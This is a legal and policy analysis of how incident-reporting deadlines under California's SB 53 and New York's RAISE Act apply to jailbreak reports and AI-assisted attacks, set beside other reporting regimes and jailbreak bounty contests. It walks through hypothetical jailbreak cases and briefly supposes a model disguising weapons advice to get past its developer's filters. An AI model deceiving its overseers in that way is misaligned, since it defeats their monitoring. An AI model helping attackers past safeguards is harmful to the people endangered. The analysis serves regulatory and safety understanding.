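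The Friday jailbreak might well be reportable under a rule like the CPSC's. Firms "should not wait for such serious injury or death to actually occur", and they have to weigh information that includes expert reports, test results and customer complaints. A confirmed bypass that gives useful help with biological weapons is at least arguably an unreasonable risk of death. The developer could reply that a product isn't defective merely because it is dangerous. The CPSC gives the example of a knife, which has to be sharp to be useful. It also considers how far a risk depends on misuse and whether that misuse was foreseeable.

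A product safety report commits a firm to less than a report under the AI laws does. The firm can state in its report that it doesn't accept that the product is defective, and the CPSC urges firms to report when in doubt. Under the AI laws, a developer has to explain why the event qualifies, which makes it harder to report the event while disputing that it qualifies.

Two recent settlements suggest that a company must report a fault even if it tries to fix it. Fitbit received reports of smartwatches burning their wearers from 2018 into 2020. It issued a software update in early 2020 to reduce overheating, but the burns continued, and it did not recall the watches until March 2022. The company agreed to pay $12.25 million, according to CPSC's *Fitbit Agrees to Pay $12.25 Million Civil Penalty* (2025). Between March 2018 and October 2022, Johnson Health Tech Trading received at least 874 reports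 of treadmills that sped up, stopped or changed speed unexpectedly, including 71 that described injuries. It changed its production twice in 2021 without reporting the defect, and agreed to pay $16.875 million, according to CPSC's *Johnson Health Tech Trading Agrees to Pay $16.875 Million Civil Penalty* (2026). Both companies had far more warning than a single email provides, so neither case shows how little information would be enough to require a report.

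### Reasonable diligence in health privacy

The US health-privacy rules made under HIPAA define what it means to "discover" a breach, a term SB 53 leaves undefined. Under section 164.404 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a hospital or insurer discovers a breach on the first day it knows of it, or would have known "by exercising reasonable diligence". It is treated as knowing what any of its staff or agents know, except the person who committed the breach.

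The hospital must notify the affected patients without unreasonable delay, and no later than 60 days after discovering the breach. If the breach affects 500 people or more, it must notify the Department of Health and Human Services at the same time. According to the department's commentary on the rule, the period starts when the hospital first knows of the incident, even if it isn't yet clear that the incident is legally a breach, so time spent checking counts toward the 60 days. If a patient tells a receptionist that a stranger has her medical records, the period may well start that day, although the hospital still has weeks to establish what happened.

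The federal rule probably counts against the credible-report reading, because it needed an express definition to make "discovered" cover knowledge the organisation ought to have had, and SB 53 has no such definition. Supporters of that reading can still cite the rule as a reporting law that uses the word in this sense.

California's data-breach statute refers to "discovery or notification" of a breach. Defenders of the confirmation reading can argue that the legislature would have used similar wording in SB 53 if it had wanted an outside report to start the deadline. Their opponents can answer that "notification" in the breach statute mainly covers notice from a vendor holding the data, so its absence from SB 53 proves little.

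### Exploited flaws under the EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software, so its subject matter is closer to AI. Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 has required manufacturers to report any "actively exploited vulnerability" in their products. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of it and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other mitigation is available. The reports go to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

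A vulnerability is actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. An outside researcher's proof that an attack works doesn't meet this test. According to the Act's recitals, which explain its provisions, manufacturers don't have to report flaws found through good-faith testing, though they can do so voluntarily.

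The Act probably doesn't cover a chatbot that people reach only through a website, and a jailbreak probably isn't a vulnerability as the Act defines it. Even if the Act covered both, the Friday email wouldn't start the 24-hour deadline, though evidence in the usage logs that a criminal had used the same text might. The Act doesn't set a time limit for checking a tip, and it has applied for less than three months, so there is little practice to show how long a check regulators will tolerate.

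### Serious incidents under the EU's code for AI models

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI applies to several of the companies that the state laws cover, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. It describes one way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce against these developers since August 2026. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, list its deadlines for a first report of a serious incident:

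| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Major disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Major security breach, such as theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious damage to people's health or rights, to property or to the environment | 15 days |

Under the code's Measure 9.3, the reporting deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. If the hospital knows only that a poisoner "used AI", the developer's deadline doesn't start until it learns that the model was its own, even if it has already read about the poisonings in the newspaper.

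In the nerve-agent example, the developer probably becomes aware of its model's involvement on Tuesday 2 February, when the engineer finds the conversation. With sixty serious injuries, the European report would be due on 17 February, the same date as in California if discovery also falls on Tuesday. If one of the victims had already died, it would be due on 12 February. A company's European file could therefore become evidence in an American case. If the file recorded awareness on Tuesday, it would be awkward for the company to claim in California that it discovered the incident the following Monday.

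Under the code, companies should also take account of outside information. The suggested methods for identifying incidents include reviewing police and media reports, social media posts and research papers. Companies must also tell users and the businesses that deploy their models how to report incidents. The first report can be brief because, as Kodama and Chen explain, the company must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. A final report, due within 60 days of resolution, covers the root cause.

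### Cybersecurity rules that share New York's wording

Each of the RAISE Act's two triggers closely resembles one in American cybersecurity law. The Department of Financial Services, which houses DIGIT, already requires banks and insurers to report certain cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The federal Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 gives companies 72 hours from when they reasonably believe that a covered incident has occurred, although the duty depends on detailed rules from the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA.

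CISA explained the phrase when it proposed those rules in 2024. It said a company may need a preliminary analysis before it can hold a reasonable belief, but it thought this should take hours rather than days, and that technical experts rather than executives would usually do it. By that reading, New York's deadline in the nerve-agent example would start with the engineer's conclusion on Tuesday, even if the company's lawyers hadn't yet reached theirs. DIGIT doesn't have to follow CISA's comments, which were about a proposal under a different statute, but no other official guidance is as close to New York's wording.

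### Four designs compared

None of these laws always starts its deadline as soon as a message arrives. American drug-safety rules come closest. A drug company must tell the Food and Drug Administration about a serious and unexpected adverse event within 15 days of "initial receipt of the information", even if it doubts the drug was responsible. This is workable because the report need only describe a patient who took the drug and became ill, whereas a developer reporting the nerve-agent attack would also have to explain how the model contributed.

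| Design | When time starts | Closest examples | Start for the nerve-agent email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt | The company receives the information | US drug-safety rules (15 days) | Monday 1 February, 9 a.m. |
| Short investigation | A prompt check gives the company good grounds to think the event happened | GDPR (72 hours); US product safety (24 hours); EU code for AI models (2 to 15 days) | Tuesday 2 February, 11 a.m. |
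| Reasonable diligence | The company knows, or would have known if it had taken proper care | US health privacy (up to 60 days) | Monday or Tuesday, even if nobody acts on the email |
| Confirmation | The company has established that the event happened | New York's cybersecurity rule for financial firms (72 hours); in part, the Cyber Resilience Act (24 hours) | Thursday 4 February at the earliest |

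The categories overlap, and product safety law in particular combines a short investigation with a diligence rule.

New York's RAISE Act is most like the laws that allow a short investigation before the deadline starts. Its standard, "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief", is close to the EDPB's "reasonable degree of certainty". Under both standards, the company has time for a prompt check, but the deadline can start before it finishes its inquiry.

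Drug-safety and health-privacy rules start the clock early and give the company time to check the report before a fairly distant deadline. The GDPR and product safety rules let the company confirm the problem first, but then require a report within days or hours. SB 53's wording is closest to a moderate version of the second approach, though its 15-day deadline is long for a law of that kind. A California developer that gets both a late start and 15 days therefore has more generous terms than most of these laws offer. This supports reading "discovering" somewhat strictly, but it can't supply the diligence standard that the legislature left out.

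A court could find this persuasive but isn't bound by any of it. The EDPB was interpreting "aware" in a European regulation, and the CPSC's ten days come from its own interpretation of a federal statute. The subject matter also differs. A company that hears of a data breach can usually check its own servers within a day, but an AI developer may need to know how many people are in hospital and what made them ill, which only doctors or the police can tell it.

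The systems also serve different purposes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviewed nine American safety-critical industries and found that few reporting systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals often call for opposite designs. A broad, early trigger suits a regulator looking for patterns in many small warnings. The state AI laws attach penalties to a short list of grave events, and a court might hesitate to apply a product safety regulator's presumptions to those events. DIGIT could still adopt the short-investigation model by regulation and set the number of hours that the EDPB left unspecified.

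## How long it takes to check a jailbreak claim

An engineer can test a jailbreak in minutes, but judging whether the answers would help someone make a weapon can take a specialist several days. No AI developer appears to have published figures for how long the whole check takes. Much of the work has little bearing on the reporting deadlines, because it assesses how serious a flaw is rather than whether a critical safety incident has happened.

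### The steps of a full check

A thorough check has seven steps, though staff can run several at once or change their order.

| Step | What staff do | Does it help to show that an incident has happened? |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Record the message and acknowledge it | No |
| Triage | Judge whether the claim is credible and urgent | Yes, if the message contains evidence of harm or of deception by the model |
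| Reproduction | Try the technique on the current model and safeguards | Only indirectly, by making the sender's account more believable |
| Universality test | Try it on a fixed set of dangerous requests | No |
| Expert grading | Ask a specialist whether the answers give real dangerous help | Yes, because the definition of catastrophic risk requires expert-level help and a material contribution |
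| Log search | Look for other people who have used the technique | Yes, because a match can connect the model to an attack |
| Legal classification | Compare the facts with the statutory list | It applies the definition but adds no facts |

The universality test matters a great deal to the people fixing the flaw. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes universal jailbreaks as the ones most likely to enable real-world harm. But neither state's definition of an incident mentions universality. If someone used a jailbreak to get expert help with a chemical weapon and seriously injured sixty people, the attack would qualify as an incident even if the jailbreak never worked again.

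Wei and Heim similarly distinguish a flaw, which is a condition that can lead to an incident, from an incident, which is an event that caused or could have caused harm. Reproduction and the universality test examine the flaw. To find out about an event, staff have to check the logs and what happened outside the company.

### Receipt and triage

To repeat a jailbreak, a developer needs to know which version of the model the sender used, and whether they used it on the developer's website, through its programming interface or inside another firm's product. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that most ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. The forms ranged from 7 fields, on OpenAI's security bounty, to 53, on one run by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. People are more likely to complete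 a short form, but staff may then have to write back for details before they can test the claim.

Recipients also told the researchers that they need to know whether a flaw is already public or soon will be, but only two of the forms included a question about this. A jailbreak that thousands of people have seen on social media needs a faster check than one in a private email.

Longpre and colleagues designed their own form after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. It follows a proposal for standard flaw reports in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and others. The form accepts every kind of flaw or incident. It first asks whether the flaw has "already caused an incident of harm" and, if the answer is yes, asks about the incident. This first question would help a developer facing a 72-hour deadline because staff could read the few reports that allege harm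 first, though the form doesn't prepare filings for regulators. A yes is only an allegation, so it wouldn't start New York's deadline by itself, but the company would find it hard to explain leaving such a report unopened for a week.

A report outside a bounty's scope can still describe an incident. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems, which runs on the bug-bounty platform Bugcrowd, according to SecurityWeek. OpenAI's safety and security teams share the triage and pass reports between them. The programme excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI may still pay for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a clear fix. Suppose a reviewer closes a submission because it concerns a jailbreak and overlooks a paragraph about sixty people in hospital. The company may still have learned facts that count under New York's law, depending on whose knowledge the law attributes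 to it.

AI-written reports slow triage. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the open-source data-transfer tool curl, wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of that year's security submissions to the project were AI-generated rubbish, and that only about 5% of all submissions had identified genuine vulnerabilities. The project stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026. These reports described ordinary software flaws, but fabricated jailbreaks would be at least as easy to produce. A model can write a convincing transcript of an answer that another model never gave, so there is good reason to test a transcript before believing it.

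Some reports may get no answer at all. In July, a researcher working with people from CERT, Carnegie Mellon University's coordination centre for security flaws, described several ways around the safeguards on Anthropic's chatbots. In December, the researcher alleged that a jailbreak still worked and that the company was not answering emails about such flaws, according to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report. This is only the researcher's account, and a slow reply doesn't prove that nobody checked the claims.

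A developer can respond much faster when the report comes from a government tester. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that it had fixed two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day of hearing about them from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body. Those flaws were closer to conventional software vulnerabilities than to jailbreaks, so they may have been simpler to fix, and OpenAI didn't have to wait for a biologist to review them.

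### Reproducing a jailbreak and testing how far it works

Models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so one failed attempt is weak evidence that a reported jailbreak doesn't work. OpenAI's public bounty accepts attacks that hijack another person's AI agent through planted text only if they work at least half the time. A threshold like that suits a bounty, but a less reliable jailbreak can still be enough for an attacker who can keep trying until it works once.

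A developer investigating an attack also has to test the version of the model that was running at the time. An engineer normally tests the current model, and if the technique fails there, the company may already have fixed the flaw. That is a reason to close a bug report, but someone could still have used the jailbreak a month earlier.

To test whether a jailbreak is universal, developers usually try it on a fixed list of forbidden questions. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two such contests for a system of filters, and Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announces a third. OpenAI's *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) set similar challenges. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the GPT-5.5 programme into a continuing private one and doubled the top reward.

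| Contest | What a participant had to do | Top reward for a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, prototype filters | Get detailed answers to ten questions with one jailbreak | $15,000 |
| Anthropic, public demo, February 2025 | Get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons | $20,000 |
| Anthropic, unreleased filters, May 2025 | Find a verified universal jailbreak for weapons topics | $25,000 |
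| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Answer ten questions with one prompt in a new chat, without setting off moderation | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, from April 2026 | The same, with five questions | $25,000, later $50,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6, from July 2026 | Defeat a preset biosafety challenge | $50,000 |

In Anthropic's first contest, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months and found no universal jailbreak. In the public demo, which ran from 3 to 10 February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed every level in the first five days, but four people had done so by the end.

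Anthropic judged only one of those four jailbreaks to be universal. A second was borderline, because the participant had to supply parts of one answer and substantially change the technique for some other questions. The other two didn't meet the criteria, although they produced detailed answers to all eight questions. Staff therefore had to use judgement even though they had a fixed test and written rules, which don't come with a stranger's email.

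The company published these findings on 13 February, three days after the demo closed, and paid the four winners a total of $55,000. New York's reporting period is also three days. The contest is only a rough guide to how long it takes to check one report. Staff had more to review because they were checking the entire contest, but they also had a head start because they had written the questions themselves and built the grading system in advance.

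The contests give some idea of how many reports might survive a full check. Jailbreak complaints are common, but more than 6,000 hours of organised effort against these filters produced only one that Anthropic accepted as universal. This helps the case for limiting the reporting duty to confirmed universal jailbreaks, because the number might be manageable. The evidence is thin, since both contests tested one company's filters around the start of 2025, and attackers and models have improved since. OpenAI announced its higher rewards in July without saying how many submissions it had received or accepted, or how long it took to assess them. Its participants sign non-disclosure agreements, so outsiders can't easily supply the figures.

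### Judging whether the answers are dangerous

In the February demo, a version of Claude graded the answers. It compared each one with an answer from an internal model without safeguards and decided whether the two shared enough detail for the submitted answer to count as harmful. The grader refused to assess about 1% of submissions overall, and 10% on one question. Anthropic later calculated that rerunning the grader would have changed the result for 0.26% of all submissions.

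Those error rates are low, but the grader measured something easier to establish than what the law requires. Two models can agree on a detailed procedure that doesn't work. As Anthropic pointed out, an attacker without such a grader would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked. A developer can't responsibly test weapon instructions that way, so it needs a specialist who can spot errors by reading them.

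For a legal assessment, the specialist also has to check whether the same information is already in books or papers. Judging whether the answers contributed to the attack requires evidence from the attack itself showing what the attackers used, because they might have ignored even excellent advice.

### Searching the logs

If the jailbreak is a fixed piece of text, the developer should be able to find exact copies in its records quickly. Reworded or translated versions are harder to find, and some business customers have contracts under which the developer keeps no record of their conversations. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that nobody misused the technique.

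Anthropic's search of its own test logs after the Hugging Face break-in gives a rough idea of how long a large search takes. OpenAI disclosed its models' role on 21 July 2026, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* appeared nine days later, on 30 July. That would meet California's 15-day limit but not New York's three-day limit. Searching for a known jailbreak should be easier because staff know what to look for, but they would have to search customers' conversations, which far outnumber test logs.

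A match proves only that someone used the technique. Staff still have to find out who that person was and whether anyone was harmed.

### What developers say about escalation

The two laws word the duty to publish incident procedures a little differently. California's law requires a company to publish how it "approaches" incidents, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law. The New York State Senate's text requires the company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A vague promise to investigate incidents promptly might therefore satisfy California's law but not New York's. Neither law requires the framework to mention outside reports or set a time limit for checking them.

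In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. SB 53 took effect shortly afterwards and made part of this compulsory, so the finding may be out of date.

OpenAI told the institute that it had protocols for AI safety incidents, with escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call staff from several departments. It didn't give the thresholds or say how an outside report would reach those staff. The Chinese developer Z.ai described a plan with a named incident commander, a round-the-clock duty roster and a 24-hour protocol for contacting government agencies in particular risk areas, such as biology. Such a roster would help a company meet a 72-hour deadline that starts on a Friday evening.

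Developers can also hear about jailbreaks from one another. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. A warning from another developer's safety team would also be an outside report, and triage staff would have good reason to take it more seriously than an anonymous email.

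### Report A: a universal jailbreak with no known misuse

Suppose the company that received the Friday email in January 2027 takes two weeks to check it.

| Date | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Friday 8 January, 6 p.m. | Receives the email |
| Monday 11 January | Rates the report credible |
| Wednesday 13 January | Reproduces the jailbreak on the current model |
| Friday 15 January | Finds that it works on all ten of its test questions |
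| Wednesday 20 January | Hears from two biologists that the answers would give real help with a weapon |
| Thursday 21 January | Finds no sign in its logs that anyone else has used the text |
| Friday 22 January | Decides with its lawyers that no critical safety incident has occurred |

Under the confirmation reading, neither California's 15-day deadline nor New York's 72-hour deadline ever starts, because the company has confirmed a flaw but no incident. Neither starts under the credible-report reading either, because the researcher's report, though credible from the start, didn't allege any harm or any deception by the model. The company's two weeks of checking therefore don't breach either state's reporting rule, and two months wouldn't either.

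Under the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act, by contrast, the report would very probably have been due by Saturday 23 January, three days after the biologists gave their opinion, or earlier if the tests on 15 January had already supported a reasonable belief.

The check could also turn up evidence that changes whether the reporting deadline starts under the current laws, such as a transcript in which the model disguises its output from the company's filters, or a match between the company's logs and a suspect in a real attack.

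### Report B: the same jailbreak and an attack

The company fixes the jailbreak at the end of January. A month later, someone releases a biological toxin in a hotel, and police announce that 62 people are seriously injured. On Monday 1 March, a journalist emails the company a conversation copied from the suspect's phone. It contains a reworded version of the January jailbreak, followed by the model's advice on preparing the toxin. The earlier log search missed the conversation because of the rewording. The company again takes two weeks to check the claim.

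| Date | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Monday 1 March, 9 a.m. | Receives the email |
| Monday 1 March, 2 p.m. | Rates it credible, because police have confirmed the injuries and the text resembles the January jailbreak |
| Tuesday 2 March, 2 p.m. | Finds the conversation in its logs, dated 12 January |
| Wednesday 3 March | Tries the jailbreak on the current model, where it fails |
| Friday 5 March | Reproduces it on an archived copy of the January version |
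| Monday 8 March, 5 p.m. | Hears from a toxicologist, who has also seen police evidence, that the answers gave expert-level help and materially contributed to the attack |
| Monday 15 March, 9 a.m. | Decides with its lawyers that this is a critical safety incident, and files in both states |

The attack clearly meets the definition, so the deadline depends on when the company discovered it or had enough facts to reasonably believe it had happened. The table does not cover the separate 24-hour duty to report imminent threats to life.

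| Reading, and when time starts | New York report due | California report due | Is a filing on 15 March at 9 a.m. in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible report, from triage on 1 March | Thursday 4 March, 2 p.m. | Tuesday 16 March | New York: nearly 11 days late. California: yes |
| Credible report, from the log match on 2 March | Friday 5 March, 2 p.m. | Wednesday 17 March | New York: nearly 10 days late. California: yes |
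| Confirmation, from the toxicologist's opinion on 8 March | Thursday 11 March, 5 p.m. | Tuesday 23 March | New York: more than 3 days late. California: yes |
| Confirmation, from the legal decision on 15 March | Thursday 18 March, 9 a.m. | Tuesday 30 March | Yes in both |

A two-week check therefore fits within California's deadline on every reading, though the strictest leaves only one day to spare. If the company had needed three weeks and filed on 22 March, it would have been late in California on the credible-report reading but not on the confirmation reading.

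In New York, the two-week check is lawful only if the 72-hour reporting period starts with the company's formal determination, which is the weaker reading of the law. The period more likely started on Tuesday 2 March, when staff found the conversation in the logs. The company should have filed a report by that Friday afternoon, stating that a toxicologist was still assessing the model's contribution, and amended it the following week.

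By Tuesday afternoon the company knew of a suspect, 62 confirmed injuries and a genuine conversation about preparing a toxin. A reasonable belief doesn't require a specialist's final opinion on each connection between them. The company might object, as in the nerve-agent case, that only a specialist could judge the model's answers, and that objection might have succeeded if the model's advice had been vaguer.

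When the jailbreak failed in Wednesday's test, an engineer following the usual bug-report procedure might have wrongly closed the report as already fixed, on the second day of New York's three-day reporting period. When a report alleges harm, the log search and a preliminary call to a toxicologist should come first, and the universality test can wait until the company has filed.

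## The 24-hour duty when an incident puts lives at imminent risk

When the developer in Report B finds the suspect's conversation in its logs, 62 people are seriously injured and some may still die. The ordinary reports go to state offices that can't treat patients or arrest anyone. For dangers like this, both states separately require the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

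### What a developer has to discover

In the California text that CounselStack reproduces, the 24-hour duty applies if a developer "discovers that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk" of someone dying or suffering serious physical injury. New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026) contains the same sentence. The developer must know that an incident has happened and that it still endangers someone. A risk to one person is enough, even if the incident needed more than 50 casualties to qualify as a critical safety incident. The duty does not apply to a threat to property alone, such as a cyberattack about to cost a bank $2 billion.

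An attack can still put lives at risk after it is over. In Report B, doctors may learn from the conversation how the attackers prepared the toxin. If the developer knows that some patients are critically ill, it should probably contact the police by 2 p.m. on Wednesday 3 March, 24 hours after it found the conversation. That is two days before New York's ordinary report is likely to be due. The duty has no exception for attacks that the police already know about.

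The 24 hours most naturally start when the developer knows about both the incident and the danger, though the text doesn't specify a starting point. If a developer has known about an incident for weeks and then learns of a new danger from it, the 24 hours would start when it learns of that danger.

The 24-hour rule lacks the "reasonable belief" wording that New York uses for ordinary reports, so a developer with strong but unconfirmed evidence might have to report to DIGIT before it had any duty to call the police. Probably no one wanted this result. Most likely, New York copied California's sentence for the 24-hour rule and kept its own older trigger for the ordinary report.

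The difference may be small in practice, because the developer only has to discover a risk to life, not be certain of harm. A specific warning from outside may establish that risk once its main details check out. The warning is weaker evidence of the incident itself, which must actually have happened.

Neither reporting section defines "imminent". In a 1994 self-defence case, *In re Christian S.*, the California Supreme Court described an imminent peril as one that "must be instantly dealt with". That test helps decide whether a killing was justified, so a court might well apply a looser one to a duty to report. A threat to release a toxin on Saturday would meet almost any definition. It is harder to say whether the risk is imminent when someone seems determined to attack but hasn't mentioned a date.

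### Why a planned first attack may fall outside the duty

Suppose someone is using the Friday jailbreak to prepare a toxin for release tomorrow, and nobody has been hurt yet. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require harm, so this probably isn't one, and the 24-hour duty can't start without an incident. The developer would then have to warn the police about a second attack but not the first, even though a warning before the first could save the most lives.

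The bill's history helps explain this. Amendments in July 2025 introduced the duty. In *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described those amendments and asked whether the attorney general was the right authority to respond quickly to an imminent threat. At the time, stolen weights counted as an incident even if nobody was hurt, so a developer that learned that terrorists had stolen its model might have had to call the police before any attack. The September amendments added the injury requirement for stolen weights but kept the 24-hour duty.

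The July analysis and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) for the September hearing give the same example of an event that developers would have to report to the police: "the detection that their model helped develop a bioweapon". This supports a wider reading, because the police would most want to hear about a weapon before anyone used it. SB 53's findings, which the Emerging Technology Observatory reproduces, also refer to informing authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks". But the item on catastrophic risk already required harm in July, so an unused weapon didn't fit the definition then either. A court is unlikely to penalise a developer because of an example in a committee paper.

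The 24-hour duty could apply before an attack if the model disguised its weapons advice to get past the developer's filter, because deceiving the developer can count as an incident even if no one is injured. But the duty would then depend on how the model delivered the advice, even though the same advice in plain English would be just as dangerous.

An accident during the preparations might also be enough. A test release that poisons a neighbour would count as an incident under the looser reading of the item on catastrophic risk, but not under the stricter one.

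One reply is that a responsible company would call the police anyway, and neither law prevents that. The federal Stored Communications Act restricts when communications providers may reveal customers' messages, though how far it covers chatbots is unsettled. Where it applies, it lets providers disclose messages to the authorities if they believe in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires it. The person who sent the warning can also call the police directly. These options are reassuring when the plot is obvious, but less so when the evidence is ambiguous and the company has to weigh a customer's privacy against a threat that may not be real.

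### Who must hear, and what else is due

When an incident puts lives at imminent risk, SB 53 requires disclosure within 24 hours to an authority that is "appropriate based on the nature of that incident", such as the police. The committee chose the police because they could respond faster. Some summaries instead treat the 24 hours as a shorter deadline for the report to Cal OES. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes disclosure to Cal OES within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent public threat, and the Institute for Law & AI uses similar shorthand.

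Cal OES is an emergency agency, so it might be an appropriate authority for some incidents, but its reporting page has no instructions for urgent reports. DIGIT, an office within a financial regulator, would rarely be the right place to report a planned poisoning. A developer that only fills in a web form at midnight may fail to meet the duty, and staff may not read the form in time.

The disclosure must also be "as required by law", a phrase that could mean several things:

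- The developer has to disclose only if some other law already requires it. This would leave the duty almost empty, because American law has no general duty to report a planned crime.
- The developer must follow other laws, such as privacy rules, when it discloses.
- Other laws help to determine which authority is appropriate.

The last meaning fits the grammar best, because the phrase ends the description of the authority. It is also compatible with following privacy rules.

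A developer that calls the police probably still has to file the ordinary report. According to the September analysis, large developers that alert law enforcement "would then still have 15 days" to report to Cal OES. California's wording is less clear, because the 15-day rule is "subject to" the 24-hour rule, which could mean that the urgent notice replaces the ordinary report. New York's law has the same structure, so developers there probably have to file both as well.

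The law lists four required items for the ordinary report but none for the urgent notice. The developer must "disclose that incident", but the text doesn't expressly require it to name a suspect or hand over conversations. A notice without those details might satisfy the law but be of little use to the police.

### Report C: a warning of a second attack

Suppose the developer in Report B has filed its ordinary reports on the hotel attack. Two days later, on Wednesday 17 March 2027, the suspect's former flatmate emails the company. The flatmate names another member of the group, who has kept some of the toxin and is using a new version of the jailbreak to plan the toxin's release at a railway station on Saturday. The email includes screenshots and that member's username.

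| Time | What happens | Deadline for telling the authority, if the 24 hours start here |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, 8 p.m. | The email arrives | Thursday, 8 p.m. |
| Wednesday, 9 p.m. | A triage contractor reads it and phones the on-call engineer | Thursday, 9 p.m. |
| Wednesday, 10.30 p.m. | The engineer finds that day's conversations about releasing the toxin at the station | Thursday, 10.30 p.m. |
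| Wednesday, 11.30 p.m. | A toxicologist says the plan could kill people | Thursday, 11.30 p.m. |
| Thursday, 9 a.m. | Lawyers and the head of safety agree that the risk is imminent | Friday, 9 a.m. |

The 24 hours most likely start at 10.30 p.m. on Wednesday. The company already knows that the hotel attack was a critical safety incident, so it only has to discover that the danger continues. The email gives a name, a place and a day, and the logs support it. The toxicologist's opinion strengthens the case, but a person with leftover toxin and a plan to release it is a risk to life even if the plan has flaws. A company that waited for its lawyers to meet on Friday morning might not call the police until Saturday, the day of the planned attack.

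The developer should call the police on Wednesday night rather than wait the full 24 hours. The police may already know who the person is, and they can check the flatmate's story far better than an engineer can.

The same group still has toxin from the hotel attack, so a developer would have a weak argument that the danger comes from the new plan and not from the attack, which is over. The argument would be stronger if the named person were a stranger who had read about the attack and copied the jailbreak. The attack would then have inspired the danger, but it would be harder to argue that it "poses" the risk.

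If the police prevent the second attack, the developer probably has no new incident to report. It may amend its report on the hotel attack to include what it has learned. If the second attack goes ahead and causes enough harm to qualify, it is a new incident with its own ordinary deadlines.

### The same warning without the hotel attack

Now suppose the hotel attack never happened. The flatmate sends the same warning, and the engineer finds the same kind of conversations at 10.30 p.m. Nobody has been hurt, and the model hasn't deceived its developer.

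| | With the hotel attack | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Has a critical safety incident happened? | Yes | No |
| Must the developer tell an authority within 24 hours? | Probably, by 10.30 p.m. on Thursday | No |
| Is an ordinary report due? | The developer has already filed it | No |
| May the developer call the police? | Yes, and it probably must | Yes, voluntarily |

The people at the railway station are in the same danger in both cases. A legislature could cover both by requiring disclosure whenever a developer discovers that someone's use of its frontier model poses an imminent risk to life, whether or not an incident has happened. The California governor's summary of the state's November proposals doesn't specify whether developers would have to report a threatened first attack. The main objection to a wider duty is that companies might send the police many private conversations that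 turn out to be harmless.

### Company policies on telling the police

For a planned first attack, a company's own policy may matter more than either state law. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) states that the company notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Automated systems flag conversations, trained staff review them, and the most serious cases are investigated further using structured criteria. The user doesn't have to mention a target, method or time. Gizmodo's earlier *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* gave a more permissive account, in which staff "can" report a case if a reviewer finds an imminent threat to others.

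Google's policy on government requests for user information, which is not specific to its chatbot, has long allowed it to share information if it reasonably believes this can prevent a death or serious physical harm. The policy doesn't require the danger to be imminent, but it also doesn't require Google to share anything.

OpenAI's policy covers more than the state laws do, because it applies to ordinary violence and doesn't depend on an earlier incident or on how much computing power went into the model. The company made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or about two a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). It gave no breakdown, so the figure doesn't show how many referrals involved jailbreaks or began with a warning from outside.

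### OpenAI's decision before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a user in Canada, and the company had to judge whether a danger was imminent. It considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). OpenAI decided that the conversations didn't meet its threshold, quoted by 1130 NewsRadio as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and banned the account without telling the police. On 10 February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school.

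O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, writing that reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning". The company had since made its criteria more flexible, and O'Leary wrote that it would refer the same account to the police if it discovered it now. The answer changed because the company changed its test, not because it reinterpreted the old one. Eight months passed between the ban and the attack, so a test that requires a date or a finished plan can miss someone who is dangerous, though the danger is easier to see after a shooting.

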